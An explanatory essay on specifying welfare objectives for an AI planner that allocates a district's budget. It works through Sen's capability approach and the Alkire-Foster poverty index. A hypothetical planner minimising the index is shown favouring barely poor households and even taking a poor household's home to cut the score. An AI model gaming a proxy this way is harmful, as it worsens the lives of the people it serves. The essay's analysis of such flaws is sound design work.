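# Specifying multidimensional welfare objectives for AI systems acting on behalf of populations

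## The question and the ideas it rests on

A multidimensional welfare measure describes how people live using several parts of their lives, such as health, schooling and housing, rather than income alone. Economists developed such measures to find out who is poor, in what respects, and whether things are getting better. The question here is whether the same measures can specify what an AI system should pursue when it allocates resources or sets policy for a whole population.

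A ministry might give an AI system a yearly budget for one district and tell it to make the district better off. This system, the planner, could build clinics, drill wells, hire teachers, pave roads or hand out cash, in thousands of combinations. To choose among them, it has to compare their predicted results, but the phrase "better off" doesn't settle whether a district that gains a clinic and loses two teachers has gained overall. So someone has to replace the phrase with something the planner can compute.

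The usual replacement is an objective function, which is a rule that assigns each predicted outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Optimisation means searching the set A of permitted plans for the plan a with the highest W(a), where W(a) is the number assigned to the plan's predicted outcome. The ministry's concerns can affect the planner's choice only through W or through the limits on A, such as the budget or a ban on forced relocation.

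Ministries can rarely measure what they care about. Surveys record income, years of schooling and whether the house has a dirt floor, but not whether a life is going well. So W will nearly always be a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the planner's principals value. The principals here are the ministry and, ideally, the people of the district.

W also has to turn the situations of all members of a population into one ranking or number. Economists call a rule that does this a social welfare function. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) examined two well-known ones in *Equality of What?*. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's welfare and prefers the larger sum. Leximin prefers the state in which the worst-off person is better off, and breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. If two people could have welfare levels of 3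 and 2, 10 and 1, or 4 and 1, leximin ranks 3 and 2 first because the worst-off person has 2 rather than 1. The utilitarian rule ranks 10 and 1 first, with a sum of 11, and ties the other two at 5.

Sen found fault with both. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as a second person does. As an illustration, let the second person's welfare be the square root of income, and let the planner divide 100 units of income between them. The sum of their welfare is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80, so the person who started with a disadvantage also ends up with less money. Leximin reverses the split and leaves the two equally well off. But leximin ignores how much people gain or lose and how many of them do, so it puts the interests of the worst-off position ahead of those of a billion others. Sen had proved that leximin can't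 be softened by giving the worse-off person priority only in conflicts with exactly one better-off person. If the rule must cover every possible pattern of welfare levels, and must rank two states using welfare information about those two alone, the softened version logically entails the full one.

### What the planner should count

The planner reaches yet another division, 50 units each, if it changes what it counts. The philosopher John Rawls judged people's advantage by their "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. If the planner counts only income from that list and favours whoever has least, it splits the money evenly, regardless of the disability. So people have to decide what welfare consists of before they can decide how to add it up. The four main candidates are resources, happiness, satisfied preferences, and capabilities,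 meaning what people are really able to do and be. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argued that none of the first three is enough by itself, though he thought each was relevant.

More resources don't always mean a higher standard of living, though resources are the easiest thing to count. Sen compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished because of a high metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. It would be odd to say that this person has the higher standard of living. Whole populations can show the same divergence. Sen notes that in Britain the death rate fell steadily between 1780 and 1820, while measures of working-class prosperity barely rose. From 1820 to 1840, prosperity seemed to rise a little, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise.

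Modern survey data support this. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reports a study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi of how well income captured shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition among Chilean households. Income in itself was not a significant determinant of these shortfalls, and its role was highly non-linear and depended on other features of the person, the household and the region. A planner that used income to find deprived households there would miss many of them.

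Happiness looks like a better candidate because people at least want it for its own sake. Sen accepts that it is valuable, but not that it is the only thing of value. His example is a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but has been made content by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. A planner that maximised reported happiness would have no reason to help this person. Being happy also differs from judging that one's life is good. Sen points out that someone can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it.

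Preference satisfaction can be defined in terms of desires or choices. Desires adjust to circumstances, and people with little hope may desire little, a problem philosophers call adaptive preferences. Anyone can observe choices, and an AI system might have records of millions. But people choose for many reasons, and someone who acts out of national pride or to benefit a great-aunt reveals little about their own well-being. Observed choices also provide no way to compare one person's welfare with another's, because each person makes only their own choices. This is a serious gap for a planner that needs the comparison to divide a budget between people.

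Sen returns to the disabled person to show what is still missing, this time supposing that he is cheerful. Helping him is expensive, so maximizing the sum of welfare gives no reason to do it. Leximin gives none either, because he is as happy as anyone else, and neither does equality of goods, because he has the same goods as everyone else. If he still has a claim to help, as most people would think, it must rest on the fact that he cannot move about.

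### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

The capability approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or reading. A capability is the person's real freedom to achieve functionings, whether or not they use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* counts feeling happy as one valuable functioning among others. Robeyns insists that both terms are neutral, since being ill is also a functioning, and some capabilities, such as the effective freedom to commit violence with impunity, are ones a society should remove. Adopting the approach therefore leaves open which capabilities matter, and philosophers disagree over whether to draw up a list.

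Conversion factors determine how much functioning a person can get out of a resource such as a bicycle, the standard example. Robeyns separates personal factors (can this person ride?), social ones (do local norms let women cycle?) and environmental ones (is there a decent road?). If a planner gave everyone in the district a bicycle, some people would gain much more mobility than others. Policy can change many of these factors. Being unable to walk restricts a person's life much less if they have a free wheelchair, level roads and accessible buses. The best way to improve mobility might therefore be to spend a good deal on roads and nothing on vehicles.

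Robeyns argues that resources are a fully reliable proxy for people's ends only if everyone has the same power to convert resources into those ends. People differ widely in that power. Some ends, such as friendship and self-respect, also have no crucial material means that a survey could count instead.

Sen illustrates the difference between functioning and capability with two people who are equally undernourished. One is starving because she is very poor, while the other has food but is fasting for religious reasons. They have the same functioning in nourishment, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat. Sen suggests accounting for this either by valuing the options a person had as well as the one they took, or by describing the functioning in more detail, so that "going without food when food is available" is a different functioning from "going without food".

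Thomas Wells's *Reasoning about Development* (2013) discusses Gandhi's 1932 "fast unto death", a protest against untouchability and a British plan for separate electorates. Gandhi's well-being was poor because he was undernourished, but as an agent pursuing his own aims he achieved a good deal, including a short-term rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar. A planner whose objective included only nutrition would have classed him with famine victims.

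### Describing, auditing and optimising

People can put a welfare measure to three different uses, and the measures economists have built come mostly from the first two.

One purpose is to describe a population. Sen asked whether women in India were worse off than men. Family income didn't show who in the family ate what, so he looked directly at death rates, illness, nourishment and the use of medical care. Women and girls fared worse on these measures, with higher mortality at most ages. The Alkire-Foster method, which counts the deprivations each person or household suffers at the same time, belongs to this tradition.

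Another use is to audit a policy, taking it as given and looking for what went wrong. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves (2025) imagine a law that requires all children to stay in school until eighteen. The auditor asks whether the law expands what the children can actually do, and may find that social norms keep girls at home in some neighbourhoods, or that the nearest school is too far away. Ratti and Graves propose the same kind of audit for medical AI tools.

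In the remaining use, the measure becomes W, the target of an optimiser, and the planner searches for whatever raises it. A measure that describes welfare well can fail as a target for a few separate reasons.

An indicator only has to correlate with what it stands for to be useful for description. Suppose households in the district with cement floors also tend to have sound roofs, some savings and a steady job. A surveyor can then learn a lot about a household from its floor. The planner, however, may find that pouring cement is the cheapest way to improve the score. The new floors are worth having, but they don't bring sound roofs, savings or jobs, so the old correlation no longer holds.

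Searching also magnifies error. Every predicted score reflects both true welfare and prediction error. A ministry that scores one plan may be wrong in either direction, but a planner that scores ten thousand and picks the highest tends to pick one whose score is too high, a problem that grows with the size of the search.

Nobody knows how to make some welfare comparisons. If nutrition has improved and housing has got worse, someone describing the district can report both changes without judging whether people are better off overall. Sen thought this entirely respectable, and asked why anyone should give up "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". But a planner with a budget to spend has to choose a plan, and whichever one it carries out will in effect make a trade-off between nutrition and housing.

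These problems are more serious when the planner has more options. A planner that sets policy for a whole district has many more opportunities to make the indicator diverge from what it is meant to measure than one that chooses between two sites for a clinic.

### Why the question is live

Algorithms in a number of countries already use measured scores to rank households for aid. People can now imagine giving such systems more authority. On 25 November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside the AI company Anthropic is that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. She also cited a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that sketched one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to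 reward in humans, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken publicly against giving up human control, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, by Amanda Castro of Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The ministry's planner is hard to classify as either, because it has a task, a budget and a principal, but decisions like which villages get a clinic are a large part of what governments do.

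Some researchers want to build concern for welfare into AI systems directly. In May 2026, Ruben Laukkonen, Seb Krier and colleagues, in *Positive Alignment*, called for AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. The group includes people at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most alignment work steers systems away from harm but leaves open what they should move towards, and they want flourishing to become "a technical target".

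Laukkonen and colleagues warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise, and against hidden assumptions about the good life that developers pass off as benevolence. They propose letting users and communities decide what a system should pursue. A personal assistant can serve each user's own idea of a good life, but a planner with one budget for a whole district has to find a way to act on all of those ideas at once.

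## How a deprivation index is computed

The Alkire-Foster method is one candidate for W that economists have worked out in great detail. It turns counts of deprivations into a single number. Sabina Alkire and James Foster set it out in papers of 2007 and 2011, and Mexico, Colombia, Bhutan and the Philippines have official poverty measures that use it. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) presents it as a general framework that leaves most of the hard choices to the user, including the dimensions, cutoffs and weights. The arithmetic is the same whatever the user picks.

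### From survey answers to a deprivation score

Suppose the ministry surveys five households in the district about nutrition, schooling, water and housing, using one indicator for each dimension. All five households are the same size, so a share of households is also a share of people.

The answers form an achievement matrix, a table with a row for each household and a column for each indicator. The entry xᵢⱼ is household i's level in indicator j. The schooling column, for instance, might hold the years completed by each household's best-educated member: 0, 4, 9, 3 and 12.

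The ministry then sets a deprivation cutoff zⱼ for each indicator. If the cutoff for schooling is six years, a household with fewer than six is deprived in schooling, and one with exactly six is not. Comparing every entry with its cutoff produces a deprivation matrix, in which gᵢⱼ is 1 if xᵢⱼ is below zⱼ and 0 otherwise. The matrix doesn't record how far a household is above or below the cutoff, so nine and twelve years of schooling both become 0, and zero and four years both become 1.

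Each indicator also gets a weight wⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. Here all four are 1/4. Household i's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations:

cᵢ = w₁gᵢ₁ + w₂gᵢ₂ + w₃gᵢ₃ + w₄gᵢ₄

A household with no deprivations scores 0, and one with all four scores 1.

| Household | Nutrition | Schooling | Water | Housing | Deprivation score | Score after censoring (k = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
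| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Who counts as poor

The method uses another threshold, the poverty cutoff k, to identify which deprived households are poor. A household is poor if its deprivation score is at least k. With k = 1/2, households 1, 2 and 3 are poor.

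The method then sets the scores of everyone else to zero, which Alkire and colleagues call censoring. Household 4 lacks schooling, but its score of 0.25 becomes zero. The justification is poverty focus, the principle that a measure of poverty shouldn't depend on how the non-poor are doing. That is reasonable for describing the poor, but it has awkward results when a planner minimises the measure.

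Two summary figures come next. The headcount ratio H is the share of people who are poor, here 3/5 = 0.6. The intensity A is the average deprivation score of the poor, here (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.75. Their product is the adjusted headcount ratio:

M0 = H × A = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

Averaging the censored scores over all five households gives the same answer, since (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.45. This is the share of all possible deprivations that the poor households suffer, which is nine out of 20 (five households with four possible deprivations each).

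The poverty rate for these five households can be 20%, 60% or 80%, depending on k. The union approach counts a household as poor if it has any deprivation, which here means setting k at 1/4 or lower. Households 1 to 4 are then poor, so H is 0.8, A is 0.625 and M0 is 0.5. The intersection approach counts a household as poor only if it has every deprivation, so k is 1. Only household 1 is then poor, so H is 0.2, A is 1 and M0 is 0.2.

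Under union and intersection, the weights don't affect who counts as poor, which is an advantage. But both are extremely sensitive to the list of dimensions. When the ministry adds a dimension, it can only increase the number of households counted as poor under union and only reduce it under intersection. Alkire and colleagues note that in many applications union classifies a very large part of the population as poor and intersection hardly anyone, which is why most users want a k in between.

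The weights matter more when k is intermediate, because they then help determine who is poor. If the ministry gave housing a weight of 1/2, a household that lacked only decent housing would count as poor. Whether equal weights are easier to defend is a separate dispute.

### Measuring how deep a deprivation goes

M0 depends on whether a household falls below a cutoff, but not on how far below it falls. If household 2's best-educated member had one year of schooling instead of four, M0 would still be 0.45.

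Two related measures use the size of the shortfall. The normalised gap is (zⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/zⱼ for anyone below the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. With a cutoff of six years, someone with three years of schooling has a gap of 1/2 and someone with none has a gap of 1. M1, the adjusted poverty gap, replaces each 1 in the deprivation matrix with the corresponding normalised gap, censors the non-poor as before, and averages the weighted totals over the population. It equals H × A × G, where G is the average gap across all the deprivations of the poor. In the district, H × A is 0.45, so if all those gaps were 1/2, M1 would be 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225.

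M2 squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. For example, suppose two poor people have three years of schooling each, and another two have one year and five years. All four are below the six-year cutoff and the average gap is 1/2 in both pairs, so M0 and M1 are the same for each pair. But the average squared gap is 0.25 for the equal pair and about 0.36 for the unequal pair, so M2 is higher for the unequal pair.

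A planner should not always use M2, because both gap measures, M1 and M2, need cardinal data, which means numbers whose sizes have a meaning, such as years or litres. Much survey data is only ordinal, which means the categories have an order but the sizes of their codes have no meaning. Suppose the surveyors code floors as 1 for dirt, 2 for rough wood and 3 for cement, with cement as the cutoff. A dirt floor then has a gap of 2/3 and a wooden one a gap of 1/3. If another team codes the same floors as 1, 8 and 10, the order is the same but the gaps become 0.9 and 0.2, so M1 changes even though the floors have not.

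M0 doesn't have this problem. If someone renumbers the floor types and adjusts the cutoff to match, the same households fall below it, so each household's deprivation score of 1 or 0 stays the same. This is a serious advantage in a target, because if W changed with the coding, the planner's choice between roads and clinics could depend on how a clerk had numbered the floor types. The drawback is that the planner gets no credit under M0 for getting a child from one year of schooling to five.

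### What else the formula guarantees

M0 also satisfies dimensional monotonicity, meaning that it falls whenever a poor person stops being deprived in something. If household 1 gets clean water, its score drops from 1 to 0.75. The household is still poor, so H remains 0.6, but A falls to about 0.67 and M0 to 0.40. A planner targeting only H would have no reason to provide the water. Many older counting measures used H alone, and Alkire and colleagues regard H's insensitivity to such improvements as one of its main faults.

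A ministry can also break the total down by place or group. M0 for the whole population is the average of its subgroups' M0 values, weighted by their shares of the population. Alkire and colleagues illustrate this with twenty invented people. Eleven live in urban households, and seven of these are poor, with an average score of 0.72. The other nine live in rural households and are all poor, with an average score of 0.44. The share of people who are poor is much higher in the rural group, at 100% against 64%, but M0 is slightly higher in the urban group, at 0.46 against 0.44, because the urban poor have many more deprivations each.

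M0 for these twenty people is 0.45, the same as in the five-household district. But H is 0.8 here and A is about 0.56, so poverty is more widespread and less intense. A ministry that looked only at M0 couldn't tell the two populations apart.

Because M0 is decomposable, a planner can predict it village by village and combine the results. If a plan affects only one village, the overall M0 changes by the difference in that village's M0 multiplied by its share of the population. The ministry can also break M0 down by group to check which groups a plan has left behind.

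It can also break the total down by dimension. The censored headcount ratio for a dimension is the share of the population that is both poor and deprived in that dimension. In the district, this is 0.6 for water and 0.4 for each of the others. Multiplying each ratio by its weight of 1/4 and adding the results gives 0.45 again. Water accounts for 0.15 of that, or a third of measured poverty. Schooling accounts for less, even though just as many households lack it, because household 4 isn't poor and so its lack of schooling isn't counted.

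Real places with almost identical totals can look very different in this breakdown. Alkire and colleagues compare Ziguinchor, a region of Senegal surveyed in 2005, with Barisal, a division of Bangladesh surveyed in 2007. M0 was 0.319 in Ziguinchor and 0.318 in Barisal. In Ziguinchor, 53.4% of people were poor and lacked safe water, compared with 2.3% in Barisal. The share who were poor and deprived in nutrition was 10.3% in Ziguinchor and 42.7% in Barisal. Someone who saw only the totals might have recommended the same programme for both.

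The percentages can be misleading when poverty is low. They always add up to 100, so one indicator can account for 80% of measured poverty simply because hardly anyone is deprived in the others.

### Why the data must describe the same household

Publishing the four dimensions' deprivation rates and averaging them would be simpler, but it wouldn't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once.

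If exactly one of five households is deprived in each dimension, every deprivation rate is 20%. When four different households have one deprivation each, none reaches the poverty cutoff of k = 1/2, so M0 is 0. When one household has all four deprivations, it is poor with a score of 1, so M0 is 0.2. Because the rates are the same in both cases, no calculation based only on them can distinguish a district where deprivations are spread across households from one where a single household has them all.

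M0 is sensitive to overlapping deprivations because of the poverty cutoff. Under the union approach no deprivations are censored, so M0 equals the weighted average of the separate deprivation rates. It would be 0.2 in both districts, though H and A would still differ, at 0.8 and 0.25 in the scattered case and 0.2 and 1 in the concentrated one. A ministry that wants M0 itself to respond to overlap therefore has to set k above the union level.

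Even then, more overlap doesn't always raise M0. The district in the table has ten deprivations. If they were spread evenly, two to a household, every household would be poor with a score of 0.5. M0 would rise from 0.45 to 0.5 because household 4's missing schooling would come with another deprivation and so would no longer be censored.

The score is the sum of a row of the matrix, so every entry in that row has to describe the same household. A ministry can't compute M0 from a nutrition survey of one set of families and a school census of another, however good each is, because together they provide only the column totals. Government departments often keep separate records, so a planner using them would first need someone to link them household by household.

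Using households as the unit also has a drawback, because it hides differences between their members. If everyone in a household gets the same score, an undernourished girl and her well-fed brother count as equally poor. Sen's comparison of women and men in India relied on data about individuals, and a household score would have hidden much of the difference.

### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

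The best-known use of M0 is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, or MPI, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. It has three dimensions, each with a weight of 1/3, and divides that weight equally among the indicators within the dimension. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) uses these ten:

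| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 in the family has died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member old enough to have done so has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-aged child is not attending, up to the age for completing class eight | 1/6 |
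| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip on foot | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Housing | the building materials are inadequate | 1/18 |
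| Standard of living | Assets | it owns few basic assets | 1/18 |

A household is counted as poor if its deprivation score is at least 1/3. It reaches that score if it is deprived in any two of the four health and education indicators, or in one of them and three of the six living-standard indicators. A household with no health or education deprivation is counted as poor only if it is deprived in all six living-standard indicators. A household that has lost a child and cooks with wood scores 4/18, or about 0.22, so it isn't counted as poor.

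The indicator definitions make it harder for some kinds of household to count as poor. Alkire and colleagues explain that a household without school-aged children counts as non-deprived in attendance. A couple in their late seventies who live alone therefore can't be deprived in attendance. They are also too old for the nutrition indicator and very unlikely to have lost a child under 18 in the past five years. These three indicators carry half the total weight, so the couple would count as poor only if they were deprived in indicators that carry most of the other half. A planner that used the index as its target would have the same gap, even if no one had decided that old people matter less.

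### The 2026 figures

The update of 12 October 2026 found that 1.2 billion (18.9%) of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries were poor. More than half of them were children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million from the previous edition on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began. However, 33 of the 89 countries with trend data have halved their MPI in fewer than 15 years.

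Changes in country coverage can't explain much if the comparison is like for like. UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) covered 109 countries, only one more, and reported 1.1 billion poor people. The share also rose, from the 18.3% given in Insights on India's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025 Report* (2025), a summary for exam candidates.

About 31% of the increase, though, or 15.8 million people, came from updated population estimates. 95 of the 108 countries had no new survey, so statisticians applied the old poverty rates to the new estimates. If poverty has fallen in one of those countries since its last survey, this method would have missed the fall and might still have added people to the total. The surveys date from 2014 to 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in multidimensional poverty* (2026).

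UNDP attributes the other 35.7 million to changing poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered, but doesn't give a figure for each. Differences in indicators can change the measured number of poor people even when their lives stay the same, for example if one survey covers nutrition and the next doesn't.

Nigeria shows how large such differences can be. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the latest survey, unadjusted, implies that 113.3 million Nigerians were poor in 2024, or 48.7% of the population. The harmonised series, which adjusts the surveys to make them comparable over time, gives 90.1 million, or 38.7%. The gap of about 23 million people is larger than the increase of 17.9 million in the harmonised series from 2021 to 2024.

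The Nigerian increase still looks real, because it appears in the series built for comparison, where the poverty rate rose from 33% to 38.7%. In *BM*, a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Abu-bashal (2026) attributes three quarters of the increase in the number of poor people to the higher rate and the rest to population growth. Nigeria's MPI rose from 0.175 in 2021 to 0.208 in 2024, and dividing each figure by that year's poverty rate (H) gives an intensity of about 53% in 2021 and 54% in 2024. Nearly all of the rise in the MPI therefore came from a larger share of people being poor, with little change in how deprived the average poor person was.

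So the first global rise since 2010 probably reflects some real worsening, but 51.5 million is a poor guide to its size. The headline figure is also a number of people rather than a share of the population. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell, but the number rose because of population growth. M0 is an average over the population, so a planner could lower it and still leave the district with more poor people than before.

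## What a system told to minimise the index would do

Suppose the ministry tells the planner to make M0 as low as possible for the five households. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that ending any deprivation costs the same for every household, whether that takes food, a school place, a well or a roof. The budget then pays for ending a fixed number of deprivations, and the planner has to decide which households to help.

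Households 1 to 5 have four, three, two, one and no deprivations, and M0 starts at 0.45. Ending one deprivation for household 1 or household 2 lowers M0 by 0.05. Household 3 is exactly on the poverty cutoff of 1/2, so ending one of its deprivations takes it out of poverty, which reduces its whole score to zero and lowers M0 by 0.10. Ending household 4's only deprivation doesn't change M0, because the method has already censored it.

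If the planner can remove only one deprivation, it therefore helps household 3, the least deprived of the three poor households. If it can remove three, it removes one from household 3 and two from household 2. Both households leave poverty and M0 drops to 0.20, but household 1 still has all four of its deprivations. Removing three deprivations from household 1 instead would lift that household out of poverty, but M0 would fall only to 0.25.

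Household 1 comes last because getting it over the cutoff lowers M0 the least per removal. Household 3's exit takes one removal and lowers M0 by 0.10. Household 2's takes two and lowers it by 0.15, or 0.075 per removal. Household 1's takes three and lowers it by 0.20, or about 0.067 per removal.

The bonus for crossing the cutoff can be much larger in the global MPI, where a living-standard indicator has a weight of only 1/18. A household that lacks schooling, electricity, sanitation and clean cooking fuel scores exactly 1/3, the poverty cutoff. Connecting it to the grid removes its whole score of 6/18 from the index. Connecting a household that stays poor afterwards removes only 1/18, so the reward for the planner is six times as large when it connects the household on the cutoff.

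The planner could even lower the index by making a poor household poorer. Household 2 has decent housing and household 3 doesn't. If the planner gave household 2's home to household 3, household 2 would have all four deprivations and household 3 would no longer be poor. M0 would fall from 0.45 to 0.40.

### Whether the richest or the poorest of the poor come first

Economists had already found this behaviour in measures of income poverty. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, asked how a policymaker who knew everyone's income should divide a fixed budget among the poor, and found that the answer depended on the measure.

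To minimise the headcount ratio, the policymaker gives everything to the people just below the poverty line, because they are the cheapest to lift over it. To minimise the average squared shortfall, the policymaker raises the poorest people to a common income and gives the rest of the poor nothing. The plain poverty gap, which adds up the shortfalls without squaring them, falls by a dollar for each dollar given to any poor person, so every division is equally good as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach the line.

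Sen's own poverty index combines the headcount ratio, the average shortfall and inequality among the poor, and minimising it can direct money to the richest of the poor, the poorest, or both. In one of Bourguignon and Fields's examples, the poverty line is $20 and ten people out of 100 are poor. One has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, which is just enough to lift two people over the line. The index starts at 0.0589. It falls to 0.0493 if the money goes to the richest of the poor and to 0.0494 if it goes to the poorest. It falls further, to 0.0450, if ten cents lifts the person with $19.90 over the line and the rest goes to the poorest.

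*Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty* (Alkire and Foster, 2016) shows that M0 is also a weighted average of the headcount ratio H and a gap measure, with a weight of k on H. A poor household's gap is the distance from the poverty cutoff k to its score, divided by the distance from k to 1. The gap is 1 for household 1, 1/2 for household 2 and 0 for household 3, which averages 0.3 over the five households. With k at 1/2, M0 is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.3, which is 0.45 again. All of the bonus for crossing the cutoff comes from the headcount part, and it grows as the ministry raises k.

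Bourguignon and Fields assumed perfect information, which no real programme has. Sahoo, Blumenstock, Niehaus and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, studied cash transfers based on things officials can check, such as housing materials, and found that the problem persists. Their fairness test requires that, as the budget grows, people expected to be poorer after the transfers so far get at least as much of each extra dollar as people expected to be richer. They proved that the best policy always passes this test for the poverty gap and the squared gap, which are convex, but that for any objective that isn't convex, there is some population in which the best policy fails. Convex here means that an extra dollar never does more good for a richer person than for a poorer one. Their theorems are about income, but M0 jumps at its cutoff in the same way as the poverty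 rate.

They also found that avoiding the jump need not cost anything. Using surveys from 34 countries that contain 76% of the world's extremely poor people, they compared policies trained to reduce the poverty rate with ones trained to reduce the poverty gap. The gap policies reduced the poverty rate itself slightly more cheaply, mainly because minimising the rate requires estimating how incomes are distributed around the line, which is much harder than the estimation needed to minimise the gap. A ministry that cares about the headcount might therefore do better by giving the planner a different target.

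Bourguignon and Fields end by suggesting that economists could start from the allocation they think is right and look for measures under which it is optimal. This is a sensible way to choose an objective for a planner. The ministry can work out the best plan for five households under a proposed objective by hand, and if that plan leaves household 1 with nothing, it can reject the objective before the planner applies it to a million households.

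### Repairing the cutoff

The ministry could get rid of the bonus by setting k at 1/4, which is the union approach. Removing a deprivation from any household, including household 4, would then lower M0 by 0.05. However, *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) cites a study of India with ten dimensions in which 97% of people were poor by this standard.

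The ministry could also drop the headcount part of M0 and keep the gap part. Alkire and Foster describe a version of this that underlies Mexico's official measure. In the district, the ministry could count a household as poor if its score is above 1/4, which picks out the same three households. It would then average how far each one is above 1/4 as a share of the maximum. Removing one deprivation from any of the three would lower this excess-only measure by about 0.067. The planner would have no reason to pass over household 1 or to prefer it, so in practice differences in cost would decide, and remote households with many deprivations are often expensive to reach.

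To give the worst-off household priority, the ministry can square the deprivation scores. Alkire and Foster call the result the squared count measure. It sets the scores of the non-poor to zero, as M0 does, then squares every score and takes the average. In the district it starts at (1 + 0.5625 + 0.25)/5 = 0.3625. The table shows how much one removal lowers each measure.

| Household helped | Score before | Fall in M0 | Fall in excess-only measure | Fall in squared count |
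|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.0875 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner now removes the first deprivation from household 1. If it can remove three, it removes two from household 1 and one from household 2, which leaves all three poor households with two deprivations each. It also no longer gains by giving household 2's home to household 3.

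But nobody leaves poverty under this plan. The headcount ratio stays at 0.6, whereas the M0 plan would have cut it to 0.2. People can reasonably disagree about which plan is better. If two deprivations at once are much worse than one, perhaps because a family can cope with a bad roof or bad water but not both, there is a case for the M0 plan, which gets two households below that level. If the harm grows with each further deprivation, the squared plan is better. The ministry decides between these views when it picks the exponent.

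Squaring also works less well than the table suggests, because the jump at the cutoff remains. Suppose there were ten equally weighted indicators instead of four, with k still at 1/2. Removing one deprivation from a household with all ten would lower its squared score from 1 to 0.81, a fall of 0.19. Removing one from a household with five would lower it from 0.25 to zero. The planner would again start with the household on the cutoff. With the MPI's weights and cutoff, the two reductions are almost equal, since an electricity connection lowers the squared score by 0.111 for a household on the cutoff and by 0.108 for one deprived in everything.

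The more reliable fix is to combine the two changes and square the excess over the cutoff. In the district, removing a deprivation then lowers the measure by about 0.11 for household 1, 0.07 for household 2 and 0.02 for household 3. This order of priority doesn't depend on the number of indicators, because a barely poor household has hardly any excess to remove.

A planner that gives priority to the worst-off also depends more on knowing who they are. In income data, the households with the largest predicted shortfalls include some of those whose predictions are most wrong. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, simulated transfers in nine African countries, using an objective that penalised squared distances from the poverty line. A rule that treated the predictions as exact concentrated the budget on a few households that looked extremely poor. A rule that adjusted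 for the uncertainty in each prediction reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget. It also achieved the same average reduction in the poverty gap with 6.7% less spending. A planner that minimises squared scores would need a similar correction.

### What sensitivity to concentrated deprivation costs

Squaring removes the exact breakdown by dimension that M0 provides. Alkire and Foster proved that no measure can have both this breakdown and a strict preference for spreading deprivations out.

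Their first condition, Dimensional Breakdown, requires that once the set of poor people is fixed, the measure is a weighted sum of components, one for each dimension. Each component must depend only on how people are doing in its dimension, and must be zero if no poor person is deprived in that dimension and positive otherwise.

The other condition, Dimensional Transfer, concerns two poor people, one of whom does no better than the other in any dimension and has all of the other's deprivations and more. If they swap achievements in one or more dimensions, so that each is then deprived in something the other isn't, the measure must fall. By the theorem, a measure can't satisfy both conditions if it treats people symmetrically and its rule for who is poor allows at least one such swap.

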